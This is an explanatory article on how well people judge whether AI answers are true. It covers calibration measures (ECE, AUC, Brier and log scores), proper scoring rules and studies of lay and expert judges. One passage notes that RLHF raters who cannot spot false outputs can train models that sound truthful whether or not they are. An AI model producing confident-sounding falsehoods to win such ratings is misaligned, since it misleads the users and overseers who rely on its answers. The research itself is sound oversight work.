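# How well people judge whether AI-generated claims are true

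## What it means for a judge of AI claims to be calibrated

People who use AI systems often have to decide whether what the system has written is true. A person who does this is a judge, and the AI system that wrote the claim is the generator. Most judges are ordinary users, but AI developers also pay people to rate their models' outputs, and use the ratings to train and test those models. Researchers study how often judges are right, and also whether they know how far to trust their own verdicts. This self-knowledge is called calibration. A judge is calibrated if, of the claims they consider 70% likely to be true, 70% are true, and so on for every other percentage.

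*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example of how a reader's confidence can go wrong. A language model answers a multiple-choice question with option C and writes an explanation. Someone reads the question and the explanation but, like most participants in the experiments the example illustrates, has no expertise in the subject and cannot check the answer. This reader puts the chance that C is correct at 95%. The correct answer is A, and the model had given C a probability of only 46%, the highest of the four options.

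C was the model's best guess and the explanation supports it, so nobody lied, but the reader never learned that the guess was uncertain.

Such misjudgements affect more than the individual reader because developers use human judgements to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training yields models that sound truthful whether or not they are. They expect the difficulty to grow as AI systems take on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Methods that let people supervise AI systems on such questions are called scalable oversight.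 Calibration can help developers find raters' errors, since a rater who gives a false claim a 55% chance of being true has flagged it for a specialist to check, while one who gives it 95% has added an error to the training data that looks like a correct label.

### Four kinds of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to at least four quantities in this field, and studies do not always keep them apart.

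Model confidence is the probability that a model's answer is right, as read from the model's outputs or its token probabilities (a token is one of the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For questions with short free answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". Measured confidence depends on the method used, including how the question is framed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the confidence that models assign to an answer presented as their own with the confidence they assign to the same answer presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when the answer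 was presented as the user's and up to 60% when it was presented as the model's own.

Expressed confidence is how sure the generator's wording is meant to sound, and it can change while the answer stays the same. In one experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed models to mention that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure, which produced several explanations of a single answer. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. The answer, that the carts then share the same velocity, was worded as sure in one explanation and as not sure in another. The instruction did not depend on the probability the model had assigned to the answer.

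Perceived confidence is how sure the judge thinks the generator is. The judge's own credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the judge gives to the claim being true. The two are easy to confuse because a reader with nothing else to go on may adopt the generator's apparent confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) separates them in an experiment. Participants saw a simulated AI's confidence in a decision about counts of dots and judged whether the decision was correct. For one group, the researchers reversed the signal, so that the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. A participant who has worked this out will see a high figure, perceive a confident AI, and conclude that it is probably wrong. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 50%, so always trusting it or never trusting it would do no better than chance, while an ideal observer of the signal could have reached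 97%.

The "human confidence" that Steyvers and colleagues measured is credence in this sense, because they asked participants for the probability that the model's answer was correct. In places they describe the same figure as people's perception of the model's confidence. The two may well coincide for participants who know nothing about the subject. But a chemist who reads a self-assured and mistaken paragraph about chemistry would see that the model sounds confident and still think it is probably wrong.

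Their main quantity, the calibration gap, is the difference between the calibration of the model's confidence and the calibration of people's confidence in its answers. Computing it takes many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and gives no frequency of correct answers to compare with a probability. The 46% and the 95% in the made-up case are therefore not yet a calibration gap.

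### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. A judge reads them all and assigns a credence of 90% to 80 of them and 60% to the other 20.

| Judge's credence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 52 | 28 | 65% |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Suppose a judge gives some AI answers a 90% chance of being right and others a 60% chance, but only 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are right. The judge is badly calibrated, because they are too confident about both groups. But they still show some discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher credences than false ones, because the answers they gave higher credence are right more often.

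Accuracy is the share of claims that the judge sorts correctly into true and false. Calculating it from credences requires a cut-off, and changing the cut-off can change the accuracy even if the credences stay the same. If the judge accepts every answer they rate above 50%, they accept all 100, of which 60 are correct. Their accuracy is then 60%, and their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept, is 100%. With the cut-off at 75%, they accept 80 answers and reject 20. They are right to accept 52 and right to reject 12, so their accuracy rises to 64%, and their false positive rate falls to 28 out of 40, or 70%.

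A judge can have any of these properties without the others. Someone who gives 60% to every one of the 100 answers is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right, but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports the same pattern in AI systems. On some datasets, a model's confidence matched its accuracy on average but was about the same for right and wrong predictions. The judge who always says 60% has no sharpness, which is the statistical term for how concentrated forecasts are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as the greatest possible sharpness subject to calibration.

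A judge might give 95% to each of the 60 right answers and 85% to each of the 40 wrong ones. This judge discriminates perfectly, and anyone who knew to set the cut-off at 90% could use the ratings to catch every error. But the judge still thinks each of the 40 wrong answers is very probably right. A judge with no discrimination can also be highly accurate if nearly everything they see is true. For example, a judge who accepts every answer from a generator that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time too.

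### Measuring a judge

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the judgements into bins by credence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), takes the distance in each bin between the average credence and the share of claims that were true, and averages these distances, weighting each bin by the number of judgements in it:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |cₖ − aₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of judgements in bin k, N the total number of judgements, cₖ the average credence in the bin and aₖ the share of its claims that were true. For the judge in the table, ECE is 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.65| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the judge's credences are off by 24 percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute distances, an underconfident judge could have the same score. This judge is overconfident, since the average credence is 84% but only 60% of the answers were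 right.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers, there are 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher credence in 52 × 12 = 624 of them, and the two tie in 52 × 28 + 8 × 12 = 1,552. The AUC is therefore (624 + 1,552 / 2) / 2,400, or about 0.58.

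Half-credit for ties matters when people answer in round numbers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts only the pairs in which the right answer is rated strictly higher. Applied literally to this judge, it would give 0.26, which would make the judge appear to prefer wrong answers. However, they name the Mann–Whitney statistic as their method, and its standard form counts ties as half.

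ECE and AUC each look at one property. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes in both. It is the average squared distance between the credence and the truth, with a true claim counted as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The 52 right answers at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each, the 28 wrong answers at 90% contribute 0.81 each, the 8 right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the 12 wrong answers at 60% contribute 0.36 each. The total is 28.8, and dividing it by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.288. Nearly four fifths of the score comes from the 28 wrong answers at 90%.

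Someone who says 60% every time gets 0.240, which is better. Someone who says 50% every time, without even knowing how often the generator is right, gets 0.250, which is also better. So this judge, who does have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, produces probabilities that are worse than those of a person who never reads the answers. The reason becomes clear if one splits the score into three parts:

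Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is ā(1 − ā), where ā is the base rate, the share of the claims the judge sees that are true. With a base rate of 60%, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, whatever the judge does. Resolution, the credit for discrimination, measures how far the share of true claims in each group departs from the base rate. Here it is 0.8 × (0.65 − 0.60)² + 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.60)² = 0.010. Reliability, which despite its name is better when it is lower, measures how far the credences are from the shares of claims that are true. Here it is 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.65)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.058. The total is 0.240 − 0.010 + 0.058 = 0.288. Overconfidence adds nearly six times as much to the total as discrimination takes off. Somebody could correct for the overconfidence by reading each 90% as 65% and each 60% as 40%.

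Since the uncertainty term depends on the claims and not on the judge, Brier scores from different sets of claims are hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports Brier scores for AI models that judged whether portraits were AI-generated and stated their confidence. The best score among the models tested in July 2026 was 0.070, for Claude Fable 5, and the worst in the study was 0.437, for Llama 4 Maverick. A constant 50% would have scored 0.25. The study defines "resolution" differently, as the average confidence on correct answers minus the average on wrong ones. By that definition, the judge in the table has a resolution of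 86% − 81%, or 5 points, rather than the 0.010 above.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what turned out to be true. With logarithms to base 2, a credence of 90% scores log₂ 0.9 = −0.15 if the claim is true and log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 if it is false. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. A credence of 50% always scores −1. The judge in the table averages −1.23. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme mistakes. A credence of 100% in a false claim gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible for one claim, but a log score of minus infinity, which leaves the judge's average at minus infinity however many later claims they get right.

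| Judge | ECE | AUC | Brier (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80 answers, 60% to 20 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.288 | −1.23 |
| 60% to every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | −0.97 |
| 95% to right answers, 85% to wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.291 | −1.14 |

The Brier score ranks the judge in the first row slightly ahead of the judge in the last row, while the log score reverses their order. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecasts are for.

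### Proper scoring rules

Unlike ECE, the Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if judges can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always worsens their expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

Suppose a judge believes that a claim has a 70% chance of being true and must choose a probability q to report. Under the Brier score, the judge's expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which equals 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². This is smallest at q = 0.7, so the judge does best by reporting the probability they believe. Replacing the square with the plain distance between credence and truth, which seems just as natural, changes the expected penalty to 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q =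 1. The judge would then have an incentive to exaggerate, because the expected penalty is 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

ECE has the opposite flaw. A judge who knows that 60% of the answers are right can get an ECE of zero by saying 60% every time, whatever they think of each answer. Judges can do something similar without intending to. Michael and colleagues had people judge debates between AI systems and found that this condition had the lowest ECE over all rounds. They attributed this to the many credences between 50% and 60%, a range in which their judges happened to be better calibrated than elsewhere. A low ECE may therefore mean that judges knew how much they knew, or only that they seldom gave confident answers, and readers also need the AUC or the Brier score to tell which.

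Researchers often convert a Brier score into a skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast. The judge in the table has a skill score of 1 − 0.288/0.240 = −0.20 relative to a constant 60%. Skill scores are useful for describing a judge's performance, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, which makes them less suitable for deciding a judge's pay.

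### Where the measurements go wrong

Binning needs many judgements. Each participant in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues judged 40 answers, which over ten bins would come to four per bin. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives each of four claims a 50% chance of being true. The share that turn out true can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and its average distance from 50% is 19 percentage points, so the judge will appear to have a sizeable calibration error. With 100 claims in the bin, the average distance is about 4 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) show in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the number of judgements needed to estimate the squared calibration error well grows in proportion to the number of bins, and that with a correction for the bias it grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins.

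Using fewer, wider bins introduces another error, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a judge gives 81% to some claims, of which 91% are true, and 99% to an equal number, of which 89% are true. If both sets go in one bin, the average credence and the share true are both 90%, so the measured error is zero. Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that with limited data the binned estimate can be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins rises with sample size. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that ECE can underestimate the true error, but reply that they care more about differences in ECE than about its absolute size. That is reasonable if the conditions they compare have similar numbers of judgements and a similar spread of credences, but it doesn't justify treating a single ECE from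 a small study as the calibration error of people in general.

A newer approach, from *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), does without bins. It uses one part of the data to fit a rule for correcting the probabilities, then measures how much the rule improves the score on the rest. If no correction helps, the probabilities were already calibrated. On average the estimate does not exceed the true error, whereas the binned ECE tends to be too high. The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. Berta and colleagues tested it on machine classifiers, which produce thousands of probabilities, but a human judge with 40 verdicts still provides too little data.

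The common response to that shortage is to pool everybody's judgements, as Steyvers and colleagues did for ECE, though they computed the AUC separately for each participant. Pooling can hide how poorly calibrated individual judges are. If one judge gives 80% to a set of answers that are all correct, and another gives 80% to an equally large set of which 60% are correct, their pooled ECE is zero, yet each of them is off by 20 points. Real judges differ a good deal in accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' debates between human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time overall, but the two best were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

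A related mistake is to treat a comparison between people as a fact about each person. In the portrait study, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.379 across 1,667 people, so the more confident participants tended to be more accurate. Someone relying on a single judge would need to know whether that judge was surer about the portraits they got right than about the ones they got wrong, which this correlation doesn't show. The study cautions that the human figure is therefore not directly comparable with its figures for the models, which it computed judgement by judgement.

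Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a flat fee of $8 or $5 regardless of their answers, so they had no financial reason to think hard about whether they meant 80% or 95%. Paying by a proper scoring rule could give them one. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, which economists favour because, in theory, even people who dislike risk do best by reporting honestly. They told participants the exact chance that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that chance. A report of q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue.

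If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins the prize 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins it 83% of the time. But if the urn turns out to be blue, the lower report raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51%. Many participants evidently found that attractive. Among those who saw the numbers, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% among those who heard only that honesty would maximise their chances. When the true chance was not 50%, the false reports of participants who saw the numbers tended towards 50%.

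This bias is a problem for research on AI judges because it can look like good calibration. If the judge in the 100-answer example reports 80% instead of 90% and 55% instead of 60%, their ECE falls from 0.24 to 0.15 even though their beliefs haven't changed. It is also unclear whether payment by score is worth the trouble. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took participants more time and effort than simply being asked, and produced larger errors. This result makes the flat fee look less like a flaw, but in both experiments the experimenters supplied the probabilities, whereas a person judging an AI's answer has to form an opinion first.

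Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by a log score, with a small deduction for each extra round. They also showed judges on screen what they would score if either answer proved correct. A similar display made reports less honest in the urn experiment, but that experiment used a different scoring rule and had money at stake. We don't know whether the display pulled these judges' reports towards 50%. The judges were still overconfident when they reported 90% or more, and if the display did pull their reports towards 50%, their real overconfidence was greater than the data show.

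## How accurately people judge ordinary AI answers

People who ask an AI system a question usually see an answer and some explanation, but no figure for the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reproduced this situation in their first experiment. They recruited 122 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read 40 questions, along with a model's answer to each and the explanation the model wrote when simply asked for one. Participants then estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

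Two of the three groups judged answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. One group judged answers from GPT-3.5 and the other judged answers from Google's PaLM 2. The third group judged short answers to trivia questions from GPT-4o, though the methods section lists the model as the smaller GPT-4o mini. All three models are now well out of date.

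The researchers selected questions by model confidence rather than at random. They measured confidence on all 14,042 MMLU test questions and on 5,000 trivia questions, using the token probabilities described above, and then chose questions spread roughly evenly from low confidence to high, 350 for each multiple-choice model and 336 for the trivia. Participants therefore saw many answers that were little better than guesses, and only 50% to 63% of the answers in the three sets were right. The even spread may also make the models look better in the comparison below, because a measure separates right answers from wrong ones more easily when its values vary widely.

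| Model and questions | Participants | AUC of participants' credences | AUC of model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 41 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 39 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 42 | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Participants' judgments separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and much less well than the models' confidence did. In all three groups, participants were also much worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, their miscalibration was mostly overconfidence, with many high credences for answers that were right much less often than those credences implied.

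After estimating how likely the AI's answer was to be right, participants in the multiple-choice groups chose an answer themselves. Across this experiment and a second one with altered explanations, they chose the AI's answer in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

People tended to reject the AI's weaker answers. It was right on 39% of the answers they rejected, compared with about half overall. Their replacement answers were also right more often than the roughly 20% expected from picking blindly among the other three options. So participants knew something about these questions, but less than the model did, and overruling it lost them slightly more correct answers than it gained. They ended up at 51% correct with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and at 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%.

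The second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied the length of the explanations as well as how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third kind was a single sentence stating the answer and the model's confidence in it, without reasons. People gave the highest credences after long explanations and the lowest after the single sentence, with short explanations in between. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured "no difference" by about four to one.

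### Other judges and later studies

Misjudging medical answers can matter more, because people may act on them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, an even older model, to answer questions from a telemedicine site, and asked four physicians to rate the answers' accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay readers each saw ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, but also 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of doctors' answers from the same site. At these rates, a reader shown equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate AI answers would judge 54% of them correctly.

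The 87% may slightly overstate how badly the readers judged the answers. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so not all of these answers were plainly false. The physicians also knew that an AI had written them. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know it rated the two about equally. The gap could partly reflect differences between the two groups of physicians, but it suggests that some of the "inaccurate" answers were better than their label.

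Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that people distinguished accurate from inaccurate advice far better than in Shekar and colleagues' study. They showed 115 lay readers 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain, rashes and a child's fever. Depending on the reply, 62% to 87% of readers agreed that accurate advice was accurate, and 11% to 36% agreed that inaccurate advice was. The averages were 75% and 23%.

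Part of the difference may come from the answer format, since these readers could choose "neutral" and often did. The errors were probably also easier to spot. Denecke and Gabarron had asked an AI service to write inaccurate replies on purpose, whereas GPT-3's errors came from ordinary attempts to answer real questions. Such errors are the model's best guesses and often look like right answers. The study also had only five inaccurate replies, and the researchers judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician.

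People in both of these studies read a finished answer, whereas participants in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) held the conversation themselves. The study gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through as if at home, and three of the four groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on doctors' list of relevant conditions. Participants then named the conditions they thought relevant, 1.33 on average, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Picking from the AI's suggestions at random would have given 34.0%, so participants' judgement added less than five points. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of the final answers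 included one.

People are not much better at judging work they have produced with an AI's help. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues at Aalto University gave people logic problems from the American law school admission test in two experiments, with 246 and 452 participants. According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), access to a language model raised scores by about 3 points in the first experiment, but people still overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from HIIT, a Helsinki research institute. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their performance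 more.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let some of them consult a model that almost always got the answers wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, with 812 people, those without AI declined 17% of the time and were right 28% of the time. Those who could consult the AI declined 1% of the time and were right 10% of the time, yet their average confidence was 75.9, against 29.6 for the others. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model, and newer ones such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of the questions correctly, so the 10% doesn't indicate how people would do with current systems. The high confidence is more worrying, because participants had no sign that the AI's answers were bad.

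*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 people. The researchers gave people an AI assistant for short reasoning puzzles and secretly varied its accuracy. People were less accurate with faulty advice than with no AI, but consulting the assistant still made them more confident.

Most of these studies found that people without special knowledge accept too many wrong answers and are too sure of them. But people also reject correct answers. On average, 14% of Denecke and Gabarron's readers disagreed that accurate advice was accurate, and 30% did so for one reply about a feverish child. Many of Bean and colleagues' participants were shown the right condition but left it out of their answers. A general warning to trust AI less would therefore lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

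### Judging truth and guessing authorship

Research on whether people can "tell" when they are reading AI text often measures whether they can guess that a machine wrote it, not whether they can judge if it is true. These judgements are separate because a machine can summarise a real event accurately and a person can write a false summary. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) therefore had participants read short news texts and rate them on two sliders, one between "machine" and "human" and the other between "fake" and "legitimate".

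In 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, ratings on the first slider did not differ significantly between machine-written and human-written texts, but about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 50 were of human-written texts, so the result is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference.

In other studies, people's accuracy at identifying the source of an answer ranged from about chance to nearly perfect. Shekar and colleagues found that lay readers guessed the source of medical answers correctly 50% to 53% of the time, and were about equally confident when right and when wrong. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians correctly identified the source of 78% of clinicians' answers and 72% of AI answers to radiation oncology questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators recognised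 chatbot answers about medication 98.6% to 100% of the time.

Length may explain much of this spread. The chatbot answers in the medication study had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers, so a reader could have done well by relying on length alone. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the two kinds of answer were about equally long.

People who are good at recognizing AI-written answers are not necessarily good at judging whether those answers are correct. Steyvers and colleagues told participants that an AI had written every answer, yet participants distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only about 0.6. Chatbot users also know that an AI wrote the answer and need to judge whether it is right. Their beliefs about the author can still affect that judgment. When Shekar and colleagues randomly labelled medical answers, readers rated accurate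 AI answers as more trustworthy if the label named a doctor, but that label made no significant difference for inaccurate AI answers.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Lack of knowledge is the best supported explanation. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that most of their participants could not have answered alone. They cite earlier work in which online workers without specialist training got 35% of similar questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who know so little about a question have little to check the AI's explanation against.

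Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested judges who knew the subject. The 19 undergraduates had passed a maths placement test, and they judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The difference was four verdicts out of 152, which is too small to show that the reasoning misled anyone. The reasoning didn't help either, presumably because the students could solve the problems themselves.

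Specialists can also recognize when a clearly written answer is wrong. In *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, four emergency physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to 17 cases. Five of the answers contained critical errors. The physicians found these about as easy to understand as the others, but rated their scientific adequacy at 4.15 on average, compared with 6.31 for the rest.

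Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% were not reliably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who rated it lower (AUCs of 0.600 and 0.579). Actual knowledge can help, as when the maths students checked an answer by solving the problem, but people can't do this when the problem is too hard for them. Wrong answers may also be harder to recognise when they come from more accurate models. Zhu and colleagues found this tendency across seven models, but they used AI systems as judges and did not repeat the comparison with people.

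When Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of AI answers in an experiment, people found longer answers more believable. This matters in practice because *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that AI answers to medical questions tend to be longer than physicians' answers. But length can't be the only reason people believe inaccurate answers. Shekar and colleagues' readers accepted 87% of inaccurate AI answers that averaged 40 words, slightly shorter than the doctors' answers.

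A third possible explanation is fluency, the ease with which a text reads. People may normally check things when they run into difficulty, and a smooth, instant answer removes that difficulty. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern, especially among novices. Shekar and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since readers found even the inaccurate AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers (4.48 against 3.97 out of 5).

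However, none of these studies varied fluency while keeping the content the same. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a "fluency trap" because participants found GPT-4's texts much more human than those of other models, but they did not measure how fluent the texts were. That result came from 918 judgements, and GPT-4 no longer stood out in the larger set of 2,318. In Steyvers and colleagues' data, people who saw only a bare sentence, with no fluent explanation to mislead them, told correct answers from incorrect ones about as poorly as people who read a hundred words. Fluent prose may raise people's confidence, but they can miss errors without it.

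The broadest explanation is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people are bad at detecting lies. According to the theory, people ordinarily believe what they are told, without considering that it might be false, until something makes them doubt it. This would explain why Marcoccia and colleagues' participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" once an answer was available, even in an experiment where they hadn't asked for it.

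If the theory applies to AI answers, people who have had reason to doubt them should check them more. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* Students who had come across AI-invented court cases several times rated their habit of checking citations 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. It is unclear which caused which, because students who check more citations will also find more invented ones.

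Payment gives a cleaner test because the experimenters decide who is offered it. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. When they repeated these terms before every question, people with access to the AI consulted it less (4.53 times in six questions instead of 5.27), declined to answer more often (8% instead of 2%) and were right more often (16% instead of 11%). Without AI, the same payments made no difference to accuracy. So people with AI had some doubts about it, which they acted on more when given a reason to be careful. But when nearly all the advice is wrong, any drop in trust raises accuracy, even if people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

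Truth-default theory also does not easily explain people who start out suspicious. Loth and colleagues found two clusters among their participants, "believers" who trusted most texts and "sceptics" who trusted few, regardless of who wrote them. After about 30 texts, accuracy fell and participants increasingly answered "fake". If people defaulted to belief when they stopped making an effort, tired participants should have answered "fake" less often.

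Most of the experiments above asked people outright whether an answer was right, which should be enough to trigger doubt. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to consider the chance of error 40 times in a row and still overestimated the AI's accuracy. They may have kept believing the answers by default, but a simpler explanation is that they did ask themselves whether the answer was wrong and had no way to find out.

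## When people should defer to an AI that is usually right, and when they do

People who cannot check an AI's answer can still ask how often the AI is right. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the AI was right only 50% to 63% of the time. This base rate affects a judge's calibration even if the judge does nothing differently.

The judge in the 100-answer example gave a credence of 90% to 87% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, and 60% to the rest. Suppose the same judge reads 1,000 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, and gives each credence to the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. The judge gives 90% to 823 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so 96% of this group are right. The judge gives 60% to the other 127 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 89% of these are right. The judge is now underconfident about both groups, after being much too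 confident in the 100-answer example.

| Share of answers that are right | Right among those rated 90% | Right among those rated 60% | Average credence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 40% | 84% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 85% | 88% | 72% | 85% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 96% | 89% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.58 |

At a base rate of 85%, the judge looks almost perfectly calibrated. The AUC is the same in all three rows because it compares right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. In every row, the judge rates 70% of the wrong answers as 90% likely to be right.

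The judge's doubts are worth less when the AI is better. With 60% of answers right, rejecting everything rated 60% raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 64%. With 95% right, the same policy throws out 127 right answers to catch 15 wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 95% to 84%. Bayes' rule shows where the change comes:

odds that the answer is right, given the rating = odds beforehand × (share of right answers that get this rating / share of wrong answers that get it)

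For a rating of 60%, the fraction is 13% / 30%, or 0.44. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the odds that its answer is right start at 1.5 to 1 and fall to 0.67 to 1 after the low rating, so the answer is probably wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1 and are still 8.4 to 1 after the same rating. A judge's rating of 60% is therefore a reason to reject an answer only if the AI is right less than about 69% of the time.

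### The hard–easy effect

In a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect, people tend to be overconfident in their own answers to hard sets of questions and underconfident in their answers to easy ones. The table shows how this can happen without any change in how people judge. The judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so when the base rate of right answers rises from 60% to 95%, the judge's average credence rises by only two points.

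Laboratory findings of overconfidence therefore depend on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the people judging them. Experimenters have good reason to include many wrong answers, since they need enough of them to study, but the same participants might be underconfident about a current system that gets nearly every everyday question right. Their poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is more likely to carry over. Even that is uncertain, because the example assumes that errors stay equally easy to spot, and a better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot. People who learn that a system is accurate may also become more confident in all its answers, which would improve their calibration without helping them find errors.

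### Relying too much and too little

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong AI advice and under-reliance when they reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Someone who copies every answer from a very accurate system does not meet this definition, however well they score.

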